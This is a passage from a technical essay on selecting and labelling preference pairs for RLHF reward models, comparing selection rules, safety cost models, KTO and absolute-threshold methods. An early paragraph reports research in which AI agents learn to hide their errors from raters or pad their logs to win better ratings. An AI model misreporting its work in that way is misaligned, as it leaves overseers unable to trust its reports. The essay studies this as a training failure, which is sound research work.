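Suppose the corruption term is exactly $C$ and the margin is 0.5. If an attacker falsifies 100 labels, strong regret over 10,000 rounds rises from 200 to 300, and the limit on rounds with an unacceptable response rises from 400 to 600. This increase is tolerable and becomes negligible as the system runs longer. But if 5% of all labels are false, $C$ grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The extra regret is then 0.05 per round, which allows an unacceptable response in up to 10% of rounds however long the system runs.

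Honest raters can cause a larger problem if they all make the same mistake. Their labels are then consistent with the wrong utility function, and the learner cannot detect this from the comparisons.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies raters who see only part of what a system did. In its examples, an agent carries out tasks in a user's terminal, and the raters read only a log of the output. An agent that hides its errors gets better ratings than it deserves, which the paper calls deceptive inflation. The opposite failure, overjustification, occurs when raters distrust a short log. The agent then learns to print detailed output to convince them that the task succeeded, even though they would rather not see that detail after a success.

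Suppose there are three versions of the Kubernetes script. The first works and prints nothing. The second fails but discards its error messages, so its log is also empty. The third fails and prints the errors. The working script is worth 1, and each failing script is worth −2. Raters who see only the logs choose between the first two at random and prefer either one to the third. If the learner shows the second script in both slots, the learner's regret as measured by the raters' choices is zero, although both responses are 3 units below the best. If the raters could run the scripts, the first would win about 95% of its duels against the second, and the same algorithm would learn to show the first.

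## Choosing pairs to train a reward model

Low strong regret requires both responses to be close to the best one available, and responses that good are often nearly identical. Such pairs are good for the user who reads them, but a reward model trained only on them is trained on few bad responses. It still has to score bad responses correctly, because best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning both rely on its scores to reject them.

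Suppose that a response's utility is one feature multiplied by an unknown weight $w$, and that two responses differ by $z$ in that feature. The better one wins with probability $p=\sigma(wz)$. The Fisher information, a standard measure of how much an observation reveals about an unknown number, is then

$$I(z)=p(1-p)\,z^2.$$

After $n$ such comparisons, the standard error of the estimated weight is about $1/\sqrt{nI}$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is highest when both responses are equally likely to be preferred, since the result of a lopsided comparison is easy to predict. The factor $z^2$ is zero for identical responses, which are each preferred half the time whatever the weight is. The table uses a weight of 1.

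| Difference | Probability that the better response wins | Information | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.002 | 40,100 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 230 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 350 |

A developer who compares responses 0.1 apart in reward needs 176 times as many labels for the same information as one who compares responses 2.4 apart. Beyond 2.4, each label gives less information as the gap grows, because the worse response almost never wins.

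How much showing the most informative pair conflicts with the user's interests depends on how far the best response is above the acceptability threshold. If it is at least 2.4 above, the most informative pair can consist of two acceptable responses. If it is 0.5 above, two acceptable responses can differ by at most 0.5, so a developer who shows only acceptable responses needs about 7.5 times as many comparisons as one who shows the most informative pair.

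With more than one feature, two responses can also be equally good for different reasons. Suppose one script is more readable by 2 units, the other is faster by 2 units, and both features have a weight of 1. The rater is equally likely to prefer either script, but the choice depends on which feature matters more to the rater, so the comparison's information about the difference between the two weights is 1.00. A pair of near-best responses is therefore uninformative only if the two have similar features.

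### Users and annotators

Liu and colleagues' two objectives, low regret for users and the best final policy from annotators' labels, lead to different choices of pairs. Even a learner that aims for low regret can include some informative pairs. With the earlier budget of 200 units of strong regret over 10,000 rounds, a learner that spreads the regret evenly shows pairs that differ by 0.02, and the standard error of the weight is still 1.0 after all 10,000 comparisons. If it instead shows the best response twice in most rounds and pairs it with a response 1.5 units worse in the other 133, the regret is the same but the standard error is 0.15. When differences are small, information grows with the square of the difference and regret only in proportion to it, so a few clearly worse responses give more information for the same regret than many slightly worse ones. With a margin of 0.5, about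 1.3% of users would see an unacceptable response. A model with many unrelated features would need a similar number of such pairs for each feature.

For the second objective, Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, ignore the quality of the displayed pairs altogether. They assume linear utility, with weights $\theta^*$, and measure only the simple regret of the response $\hat a_n$ that the trained model picks for each prompt $n$:

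$$\max_n\,\langle\theta^*,\,a_n^*-\hat a_n\rangle,$$

where $a_n^*$ is the best candidate. The simple regret defined earlier was an average over prompts, but this one is the shortfall on the worst prompt. If it is below the margin, the model's pick is acceptable on every prompt in the set.

ODPO picks all the pairs before anyone labels them, which fits the usual practice of sending annotators a large batch. It uses the feature differences between all candidate responses to the same prompt to compute how often annotators should label each pair, so that no direction in feature space remains poorly measured. Statisticians call this an optimal design. After the annotators label the selected pairs, the developer fits the weights once. In one illustration, the two best options lie close together, so comparing them provides almost no information, and comparing either with a worse option in a different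 direction is more useful.

Scheid and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on simple regret that match up to constants and logarithmic factors. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give the typical rate for this line of work as $d/\sqrt T$, with $d$ features and $T$ labels. For ten features and 10,000 labels, this equals 0.1, the same as the regret per round of the linear algorithms that keep both responses good. Worst-case theory therefore doesn't show that keeping both responses good slows learning, although the offline guarantee is stronger because it covers every prompt, not just the average one.

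The constants in Scheid and colleagues' error bound are large. With ten features and 95% confidence, the bound requires about 2.7 million labels to guarantee a simple regret below 0.5. Scheid and colleagues put the usual number of labelled pairs between 1,000 and 100,000, so a developer with a dataset of ordinary size has to rely on experiments rather than this guarantee.

### Learning from the difference in quality

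If only annotators see the pairs, a developer can choose them solely for their value in training. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that the difference in quality between the two responses matters more than how good either one is. They hypothesize that preference training on some pairs makes a model's responses better than the preferred one, even though that response is no better than what the model already writes and training the model to imitate it is useless or harmful.

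They first tested this on the number of bold section headings in a response, which is easy to count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote 5.9 on average. Training it to imitate responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4, but using DPO to make it prefer three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with almost every word turned into a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the number to 1.1, and training on pairs with three headings in both responses left it nearly unchanged at 6.1. The experiment also shows the effect of the missing zero point, since a reader who prefers three headings to two probably doesn't want 81.

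In a larger experiment, Geng and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had only had supervised training and averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. They generated every preferred response with a 3-billion-parameter model and every rejected response with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using model size instead of a judge to decide which response to prefer. DPO on these pairs raised the average to 63.4. DPO on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which uses responses from much larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o ratings, raised it to 63.0. GPT-4o rated the preferred responses in their dataset 3.98 out of 5 and those in the original 4.44.

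Their theory explains how a strong student can learn from two weak teachers. In a simple classification problem, each model is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the true one. Suppose the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 60% and 53%. Preference training pushes the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. Subtracting the worse teacher's direction from the better one's gives a direction that points partly towards the truth, even if both teachers are poor. The rest of that difference is error, but in a space with many dimensions it is usually almost at right angles to the student's own errors. Training for the right length of time therefore improves the student, but if it continues for too long, the student starts to copy the teachers' mistakes.

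Geng and colleagues also trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes. Results improved as the difference in average quality grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. The quality of the preferred response mattered too, but only up to about the level of the model being trained.

Two of the 21 datasets made the model worse. In both, the preferred responses came from the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, and the rejected ones from models with 32 or 14 billion, so both responses were good. Training lowered the likelihood of both, the displacement that Razin and colleagues studied. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially damaging when both responses are much better than those of the model being trained, because training then makes good behavior less likely.

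### Nine selection rules compared

All of these results concern fine-tuned models. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested selection rules for both purposes. For each of about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, they collected responses from 30 open models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. An ensemble of 20 small networks predicted each response's utility, and the spread of their predictions measured the uncertainty. For each prompt, a selection rule then picked two responses and a judge compared them. After each batch of 64 prompts, they trained the ensemble on the results.

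The judge, a large language model called Qwen 3 235B, rated each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The response with the higher average won, and the training data recorded only which response won.

Melikidze and colleagues trained a new Bradley-Terry reward model on each finished dataset and scored it on the benchmark RewardBench 2. They also fine-tuned a chat model on each dataset with DPO and averaged its scores on four benchmarks. Both models started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Gains are relative to starting scores of 0.290 on RewardBench 2 and 0.506 on the chat model's four-benchmark average.

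| Rule | Pair it selects | Judge's mean score, preferred / rejected | Reward-model gain | Fine-tuning gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | 4.52 / 3.56 | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| UltraFeedback | Best of four random responses and one of the other three | 4.75 / 3.81 | 0.287 | 0.036 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst of all 30, by the judge's scores | 4.93 / 1.61 | 0.318 | 0.111 |
| DeltaQwen | A 32-billion-parameter model's response over a 0.6-billion one's | 4.55 / 2.92 | 0.100 | 0.137 |
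| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain result | 3.67 / 3.16 | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | Highest scorers in two random draws | 4.86 / 4.58 | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| MaxMinLCB | Best cautious choice and its strongest rival | 4.86 / 4.68 | 0.230 | 0.016 |
| DRTS | Highest scorer in one draw, lowest in another | 4.75 / 1.97 | 0.312 | 0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the highest optimistic win probability | 4.71 / 2.11 | 0.339 | 0.120 |

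As intended, Double Thompson Sampling and MaxMinLCB chose pairs in which both responses scored well, above 4.5 on average, so they would have been the best rules for users reading the pairs. But reward models trained on these pairs improved less than those trained on random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues conclude that minimizing regret is a poor objective for collecting preference data.

The paper's own rules, Double Reversed Thompson Sampling (DRTS) and DeltaUCB, apply the delta learning hypothesis by pairing a response that is probably good with one that is probably bad. The judge has to rate only two responses per prompt, compared with all 30 for MaxMin. The rejected responses scored about 2, which the judge's instructions for helpfulness define as partially incorrect, with errors that may confuse the reader.

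A large difference in quality isn't enough to train a good reward model. DeltaQwen's responses differ by 1.6 points, and the chat model fine-tuned on them had the highest average, but the reward model trained on them was by far the worst. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity. Every preferred response comes from one model and every rejected response from a smaller one, so a reward model can lower its loss just by recognising the larger model's style. That is little help on RewardBench 2, where it has to rank other responses. The lack of diversity matters less for fine-tuning, because the chat model only needs a direction to change in. InfoMax's pairs, by contrast, differ by only half a point. They trained a slightly better reward model than random pairs did, but hardly improved the chat model.

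### How firm the results are

It is uncertain whether the new rules beat random pairs in reward modeling. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, the mean gain was 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, almost the same as the 0.278 from the single run with random pairs. DeltaUCB's 0.339 is about five standard deviations above its five-seed mean, too large a gap to be chance. The repeated runs may have used different settings, since the researchers tuned each rule separately for reward models and for fine-tuning.

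They also tried three other sets of prompts. DeltaUCB beat random pairs on all three in reward-model gain, but by only 0.02 to 0.04, where differences below 0.02 are treated as noise. Double Thompson Sampling and MaxMinLCB fell below random pairs on all four sets, though once by a negligible 0.004. Their gains averaged 0.23 and 0.22 over the four sets, compared with 0.28 for random pairs. The evidence that pairs of good responses train worse reward models is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular alternative way of choosing pairs.

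In fine-tuning with DPO, the new rules kept their advantage in the repeated runs, with mean gains of 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB. The chat model did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules than with 60,000 random ones. Much of the gain comes from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares the chat model's answers with those of a baseline. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain is 0.083 for DRTS, 0.077 for DeltaQwen and 0.036 for random pairs.

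The ranking also depends on the training method. With IPO, an alternative to DPO, Double Thompson Sampling gained 0.128, about the same as DeltaUCB and random pairs, while InfoMax cut the model's accuracy on school mathematics from 76% to almost zero. With SimPO, another alternative, random pairs gained 0.166 and DRTS 0.181.

These figures only partly fit the plateau that Geng and colleagues found. The random pairs differ by 0.96 points, well above 0.55, so they should have worked about as well as DRTS's pairs. They nearly did under SimPO, but not under DPO. The two papers used different judges and averaged the differences in different ways, so the point at which larger differences stop helping may not be the same in both.

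No user saw any of these pairs, so the experiment can't show how often a rejected response scoring 2 would have misled someone, whether people would keep using a chatbot that showed them such a response with nearly every question, or whether they would choose as consistently as the judge. The judge agreed with UltraFeedback's existing labels only 77% of the time. The pool of 30 models also made bad responses easy to find. A company that samples twice from its own best model would have a much narrower range of responses to choose from, and DRTS might find no response that scores as low as 2.

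A company can also show its users pairs of good responses and send pairs with a bad response to paid annotators or a judge. This avoids most of the conflict between the two purposes, provided the annotators want roughly what the users want. Melikidze and colleagues didn't test such a mixture.

### Preference pairs from the best of N

MaxMin is an extreme form of a common practice in which developers generate $N$ responses to a prompt and pair the best, as the preferred response, with the worst or a random one of the others. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) study what a reward model learns from such pairs and how large $N$ should be.

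They get an exact answer when the rejected response is a separate random draw. With unlimited data, a response's score is the logarithm of its probability of being the best of $N$, divided by its ordinary probability, plus a constant for each prompt. Let $F(y)$ be the share of the model's responses that are no better than $y$. If no single response is common, the difference between two scores is approximately

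$$(N-1)\log\frac{F(y)}{F(y')}.$$

The scores rank the responses correctly, but the size of the differences between scores depends on how the developer collected the data. The scores of a response better than 90% of the others and one better than 50% differ by 0.59 when $N=2$ and by 8.8 when $N=16$. The developer therefore can't use the difference to measure how much better one response is than the other.

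Larger score differences are easier to learn from a few labels, because a small estimation error doesn't reverse the order. But a larger $N$ narrows the range of comparisons. When the rejected response is a random one of the $N$, both responses are below the model's median in 25% of pairs for $N=2$ and in one in 65,536 for $N=16$. With a large $N$, the reward model therefore learns what separates the best responses from the rest, but little about how the rest compare with one another. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large $N$ when labels are scarce and a small one when they are plentiful.

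In their synthetic data, a large $N$ was better for small datasets. With about 8,000 labels or more, $N=2$ was at least as good, and with 131,072 labels it was up to ten percentage points more accurate than $N=8$. On UltraFeedback prompts, the advantage of a large $N$ disappeared as the dataset grew, but a small $N$ never did better. On these prompts, 2,048 labels with $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 labels with $N=2$, but required generating twice as many responses.

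*ActiveUltraFeedback* provides a rough check, since MaxMin is this method with $N=30$ and random selection is the same method with $N=2$. MaxMin's lead over random selection on RewardBench 2 was 0.040 with 60,000 prompts, 0.102 with 80,000, 0.056 with 140,000 and −0.016 with 272,000. The lead is gone in the largest dataset, as Pukdee and colleagues would predict. This is only weak support, because the four datasets contain different kinds of prompts and each figure comes from one run.

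Pukdee and colleagues also varied the quality of the pool from which they drew the $N$ candidates. Their theory implies that a reward model separates two responses better if the pool contains many responses of intermediate quality. On a safety dataset, adding low-scoring responses to the pool made the reward model more accurate, while adding high-scoring ones made it much less accurate. Learning to tell harmful responses from acceptable ones apparently requires enough poor responses in the pool. The mathematics results are harder to interpret, because removing medium-scoring responses helped, which seems to contradict the prediction. They argue that the generating model was already strong, so even its medium-scoring responses scored higher than most of the wrong answers in the test. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

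### Whether near-ties are worth labeling

Zhao and Jun seem to recommend pairs with a small difference in quality rather than a large one. They argue that pairs with nearly equal utility are the most informative, because the developer doesn't yet know which response is better.

Their greedy rule keeps a confidence interval for the utility difference in each pair and selects for labeling the pair whose interval has to shrink the most before it excludes zero. Suppose one difference is estimated at 2.0, plus or minus 1.5, and another at 0.2, plus or minus 0.5. A rule that only reduces uncertainty would pick the first pair. The greedy rule picks the second, because the first interval is already entirely above zero, so that pair's winner is clear.

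They prove that the greedy rule can need far fewer labels than a rule based on uncertainty alone. In their example, each of $d$ pairs tests a different feature. All the features have weight 1 except the last, whose weight $\varepsilon$ is small. To rank every pair correctly, the uncertainty rule needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels, while the greedy rule needs $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. For 100 pairs and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

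The information formula reconciles this with the earlier results. Every pair in the example has a feature difference of length 1, so $z^2$ is constant and the even match is the most informative because it maximizes $p(1-p)$. In the calculation with one feature, an even match is possible only if $z$ is close to zero, so the comparison provides almost no information. Near-ties are informative when the two responses differ in substance but are about equally good. Double Thompson Sampling and MaxMinLCB also select near-ties, but only among the best responses, so their data leave out weaker ones.

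The papers also differ in what they select. Zhao and Jun start from a fixed set with two responses per prompt and decide which prompts to label, whereas Melikidze and colleagues label every prompt and decide which responses to compare. Zhao and Jun largely agree with Pukdee and colleagues about the order in which to label pairs. Under the greedy rule, pairs with a clear winner need few labels and soon drop out, leaving the remaining labels for close ones. The advice on $N$ similarly starts with clear differences and moves to finer ones as labels accumulate. None of the three papers compares the greedy rule with DRTS or DeltaUCB, so it is an open question which would train the better reward model.

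They disagree more about what a reward model is for. Zhao and Jun object to simple regret because a model can identify the best response and still confuse the second with the third. The objection is fair if reinforcement learning will use all the scores, but their own goal counts every reversed pair as a full error. Determining which of two responses is better when their utilities differ by 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 labels, and getting it wrong lowers a user's utility by 0.01. The order of two nearly equal responses matters much more if the acceptability threshold lies between them, but a rule that uses only comparisons can't pick out those pairs.

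## Adding an absolute standard to comparisons

To find the pairs in which only one response is acceptable, a developer has to ask raters for more than which response is better. Raters can be allowed to reject both responses, or they can label or rate each one separately, or compare each with a response that only just meets the standard. All of these can supply the constant that comparisons alone leave undetermined, but some training methods then discard it.

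### An outside option

Rho and Lee let the rater choose neither response, which economists call an outside option. They give this choice a score of zero. If the rater sees $J$ responses to a prompt, the probabilities are

$$P(y_i)=\frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{J}e^{R(x,y_j)}},\qquad P(\text{neither})=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{J}e^{R(x,y_j)}}.$$

The loss is still the negative log-probability of the rater's choice. But adding a constant to all the responses' scores now changes the probabilities, because the 1 in the denominator stays where it is. Dividing the first formula by the second gives

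$$R(x,y_i)=\log\frac{P(y_i)}{P(\text{neither})},$$

so the score is the log-odds of choosing the response over taking neither. A positive score means that the response is acceptable. The score already allows for a different threshold on each prompt, so the developer doesn't have to estimate the threshold separately.

The two pairs of Kubernetes scripts, worth +2 and +1 for prompt A and −1 and −2 for prompt B, now produce different votes.

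| Choice | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Better script | 67% | 24% |
| Worse script | 24% | 9% |
| Neither | 9% | 67% |

As before, 73% of the raters who pick a script pick the better one on each prompt. Only the "neither" votes show which user received working scripts.

A positive score is a fairly weak standard, since 48% of raters would still reject a response with a score of 0.1 if they saw it on its own. For 95% of raters to accept a response, its score must be at least $\log 19$, or about 2.9.

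The formula also assumes that a rater's errors about different responses are independent. Rho and Lee consider this tolerable but say that closely related alternatives would need a richer model. A learner with low strong regret often shows two nearly identical responses. A rater who misjudges one will misjudge the other in the same way, so the pair gets only as many votes as one response would. The fitted scores are then too low by up to $\log 2$, or 0.69, and a response that deserves +0.5 could get −0.19.

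Rho and Lee warn developers not to rebalance the data. Suppose raters choose "neither" 10% of the time and each of two responses 45% of the time. Resampling until all three choices are equally common would lower every score by $\log(0.45/0.10)$, or about 1.5, making many acceptable responses appear unacceptable. A high share of "neither" votes means the language model needs to improve.

### A stopping rule and its costs

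Rho and Lee use the scores to decide when to stop sampling. The system generates responses in batches and, after each batch, checks whether the best score so far exceeds a threshold. If it does, the system returns the response with that score. If no score ever exceeds the threshold, the system can return its best response anyway or return nothing.

For speed, the threshold is zero. For reliability, it rises with the number of responses drawn, since more draws give the reward model more chances to overrate a bad one. If $F(s)$ is the share of responses to hard prompts that score $s$ or less, the threshold $\tau_N$ after $N$ draws satisfies

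$$F(\tau_N)^N=F(0).$$

With the threshold $\tau_N$, the best of $N$ responses is as likely to pass as a single response is to score above zero. If that probability is 0.5%, the best of 32 would score above zero 15% of the time but would exceed $\tau_{32}$ only 0.5% of the time. Checking after 16 draws and again after 32 raises the overall chance of passing to about 0.75%.

To find the hard prompts, Rho and Lee generated 150 responses to each of 500 prompts and kept those for which significantly fewer than 5% of responses had a positive score, which in practice means at most one of the 150. But the scores come from the same reward model that the threshold is supposed to guard against. A prompt on which the model often approves bad responses would not count as hard, so the calibration leaves out some of the prompts where it is most needed.

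In a test of the rule, a small language model continued the openings of negative film reviews, and a sentiment classifier replaced human raters. A continuation was acceptable if the classifier labeled it positive. The table compares ordinary best-of-32 sampling with two batches of 16.

| | Best of 32 | Two batches, raised threshold | Two batches, threshold zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable responses approved | 210 | 63 | 225 |
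| Acceptable responses rejected | 74 | 548 | 73 |
| Share of approved responses that are unacceptable | 12.0% | 5.7% | 13.0% |
| Share of unacceptable responses approved | 54.1% | 15.8% | 54.0% |
| Share of acceptable responses approved | 95.4% | 65.7% | 95.4% |

(The counts for each method add up to 2,000, although Rho and Lee describe a test on 1,000 prompts.)

The raised threshold prevents 147 false approvals but rejects 474 more acceptable responses, so it is worth using if showing an unacceptable response is at least 3.2 times as bad as withholding an acceptable one. That is probably true of medical advice and probably false of film reviews. The zero threshold doesn't improve reliability, but it cuts the average generation time from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds.

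All of these choices were simulated, and the outside option had the same value for every prompt. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn a fixed threshold from such votes, but it doesn't test whether the model can learn one that varies with the prompt.

### Safety labels

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) collected absolute safety judgments along with comparisons. Crowdworkers first checked each response against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then compared two responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness comparisons trained an ordinary reward model, and the harmlessness data trained a cost model $C(x,y)$, which gives more harmful responses higher scores.

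For a pair in which $y^h$ is more harmful than $y^l$, with labels $s$ of +1 for harmful and −1 for safe, the cost model's loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y^h)-C(x,y^l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_hC(x,y^h)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_lC(x,y^l)\big).$$

The first term is the usual comparison loss, and the other two use the labels to push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of safe ones below. Dai and colleagues interpret each label as a comparison with an imaginary response on the boundary, where the cost is zero. Nobody has to write this response or show it to the rater.

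Training then maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on cost. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less, but this was hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. After three rounds of training, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of the model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, down from 53.08%. If the model writes both responses in a pair, at most 4.9% of pairs on such prompts contain a harmful one, a bound that a win rate could not provide.

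The limit on average cost allows very safe responses to offset harmful ones, a weakness that *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls "safety compensation". If 90% of responses have a cost of −1 and 10% have a cost of +9, the average is zero, which satisfies the limit.

Later papers differ in how they train the cost model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) sets the threshold between harmful and harmless at zero but trains its cost model on comparisons alone. A high-confidence guarantee that the average cost is below zero is then weak evidence of harmlessness unless something else fixes the zero point.

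In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) train only on labels. They argue that comparisons outweigh labels when both are used, because $k$ responses to a prompt produce $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ labels. A safe response could then get a positive cost just because it is less safe than the others.

This objection seems wrong for Dai and colleagues' loss, which includes both labels with every comparison, so each label is repeated as often as its response is compared. Suppose the safe response with the highest cost has a cost above zero. A comparison with a safer response pushes its cost up with a gradient of size at most 0.5, while its label in the same pair pushes the cost down with a gradient of size more than 0.5. A comparison with a harmful response also pushes the cost down. If the scores could move independently, the cost would therefore fall below zero.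 In a real network, the responses share parameters, so mistakes can still occur.

Pandit and colleagues have better evidence from their tests. Of 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model, the Safe RLHF cost model approved 94, and human experts judged 86 of those safe. The labels-only model approved 786, of which the experts judged 714 safe. About 91% of each model's approvals were therefore correct, but the cost model rejected hundreds of safe responses. Pandit and colleagues think it reacts to alarming words. For example, it marked as unsafe a response that told a novelist's character to call a locksmith. A zero point in the wrong place would produce the same pattern. The comparison favours the labels-only model because the prompts came from its creators' own test set. However, that model also did far better on XSTest, an outside benchmark that mixes harmless prompts that sound dangerous with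 truly harmful ones.

In human comparisons against Safe RLHF, Pandit and colleagues' model had a win rate of 54% for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness. The abstract rounds both to about 60%. The paper's "certifiable" guarantee applies only to average cost, so a single response can still be harmful.

It isn't clear that dropping the comparisons helped. When Dai and colleagues used a plain safety classifier as the cost signal, it reduced harm much less than their combined model did. The two papers used different data and different ways of enforcing the limit, so their results don't settle the question. Using both labels and comparisons seems sensible, since the labels fix the zero point and the comparisons show which of two harmful responses is closer to safe.

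A safety label is also narrower than a label for acceptability. Both scripts for prompt B are perfectly safe, and neither works.

### Labels without comparisons

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, introduced in *KTO* (2024), trains a language model on single responses labelled desirable or undesirable. Like DPO, it needs no separate reward model and uses the log-ratio $\ell(x,y)$ between a response's probabilities under the trained and reference policies. Up to a weight for each kind of label, its loss is

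$$1-\sigma\big(\beta[\ell(x,y)-z]\big)\ \text{ if } y \text{ is desirable},\qquad 1-\sigma\big(\beta[z-\ell(x,y)]\big)\ \text{ if it is not}.$$

The baseline $z$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained policy and the reference policy, averaged over prompts. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which applies the method to image generators, traces this baseline to prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point.

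With correct acceptability labels, KTO treats the two Kubernetes prompts differently. Its objective favors making both of A's scripts more likely and both of B's less likely, whereas DPO's would only raise the better script's probability relative to the worse one's. But the trained model still doesn't have a score for acceptability. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the responses to a prompt can't all become more likely, even if every possible response is acceptable. For prompt B, the lost probability goes to responses that nobody has rated, and the model has no output that would indicate that its best script doesn't work.

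KTO matched or beat preference-based methods in its own 2024 experiments. In late 2025, *MR-Align* adapted it to make reasoning models more factual and described KTO as robust to an imbalance between positive and negative labels. However, Rho and Lee point out that researchers often label the winner of a comparison "desirable". Under this conversion, the better script for prompt B becomes a good example just because it won, so the training labels no longer reflect an absolute standard.

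### Ratings combined with comparisons

A rating gives more detail than a yes-or-no label. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected ratings and comparisons for the same prompts and responses to test reward models trained on either. Annotators first rated each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness and several other qualities. They then chose the better response and marked it as slightly better, better or much better.

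A reward model trained on the ratings is fitted by regression, minimising the squared difference between its prediction and the annotator's rating. Its scores are therefore on the same scale as the ratings. If a developer decides that 3 out of 5 is acceptable, the model can predict whether a response meets that standard.

The regression model trained only on helpfulness scored 93.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model ranks the better of two responses higher. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored 91.5, and a version that gave more weight to strong preferences scored 92.7. Wang and colleagues got the best results by training a regression model first and then continuing with weighted comparisons, which raised the score to 93.7. A further adjustment brought it to 94.1, the highest of more than 140 models in October 2024.

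The second stage improves the ranking but can make the threshold unreliable. Each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down by the same amount, so the average score may stay roughly the same. But the loss doesn't correct the average if it drifts, or keep the gaps between scores from growing until a score of 3 no longer means what it did. RewardBench can't detect either change because it only tests rankings. A developer who needs the threshold could keep the regression loss in the second stage, as Safe RLHF does with its labels, or check the final scores against new ratings.

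### "Both are bad" votes

Wang and colleagues also let their annotators choose "Neither response is valid" when both responses were too poor to make picking a winner worthwhile. Skipped tasks and "neither" votes left fewer than 10% of the samples with under three useful annotations. The dataset omits the "neither" votes, so the training data lost direct evidence about the threshold. In Rho and Lee's model, removing all of these votes is the extreme case of rebalancing, and the scores can then rise without limit.

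On Chatbot Arena, users can also vote that both chatbots' answers are bad. A Bradley-Terry ranking of the chatbots can only count such a vote as a tie or leave it out, so the ranking doesn't measure how often the top chatbot fails.

The votes could be used to estimate absolute failure rates. Suppose users vote "both are bad" in 2% of the battles between chatbots A and B, in 4% of those between A and C, and in 8% of those between B and C. If failures are independent, each figure is the product of two failure rates, which makes A's rate

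$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02\times 0.04}{0.08}}=10\%.$$

B's failure rate is 20% and C's is 40%. In practice, the method is unreliable because the same prompts are hard for every chatbot. If all three chatbots fail on the same 10% of prompts and on no others, every pair fails together 10% of the time, and the formula gives each chatbot a failure rate of 32% instead of 10%. Voting on each answer separately would avoid this problem.

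### A fixed response at the threshold

Dai and colleagues' boundary response is imaginary, but a developer could use a real one. Raters would compare other responses with an anchor that is only just acceptable, such as a script that works but takes as long as the user would tolerate. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response is acceptable if raters prefer it to the anchor at least half the time.

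Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of comparisons needed to establish that the true win rate is above one half. If it is one half or less, the chance of observing a rate of at least $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ in $n$ independent comparisons is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. For an observed rate of 0.6, this bound falls below 5% at 150 comparisons. It takes 600 comparisons for an observed rate of 0.55 and ten for a rate of 0.9.

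A response with a true win rate of 0.6 will score below 0.6 in about half of all tests. With 600 comparisons and a pass mark of 0.55, the developer can limit false passes and false failures to 5% each. To certify both responses in a pair at 95% confidence, the developer must divide the permitted error between them. Each response then needs 185 comparisons if its observed win rate is 0.6, for a total of 370.

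That is too many for a chatbot response that one user will read once. A reward model can instead learn from comparisons spread over many responses. If the developer fixes the anchor's score at zero, a comparison with it adds $-\log\sigma(R(x,y))$ to the loss when the response wins and $-\log\sigma(-R(x,y))$ when it loses. A safety label adds the same terms, except that a high score is now good. Comparing a response with an anchor is therefore equivalent to labelling it, if the rater applies the same standard in both cases.

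A real anchor shows the rater exactly what the standard is, but any error in choosing it affects how every response is judged. If the anchor is 0.5 below the true threshold, a response with a true win rate of 0.6 against it is only 0.41 above the anchor, so it is still unacceptable. Each prompt also needs its own anchor, since a barely acceptable script doesn't help in judging a poem. If preferences are cyclic, a response can beat the anchor and lose to other responses that the anchor beats.

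### Combining duels with direct measurements

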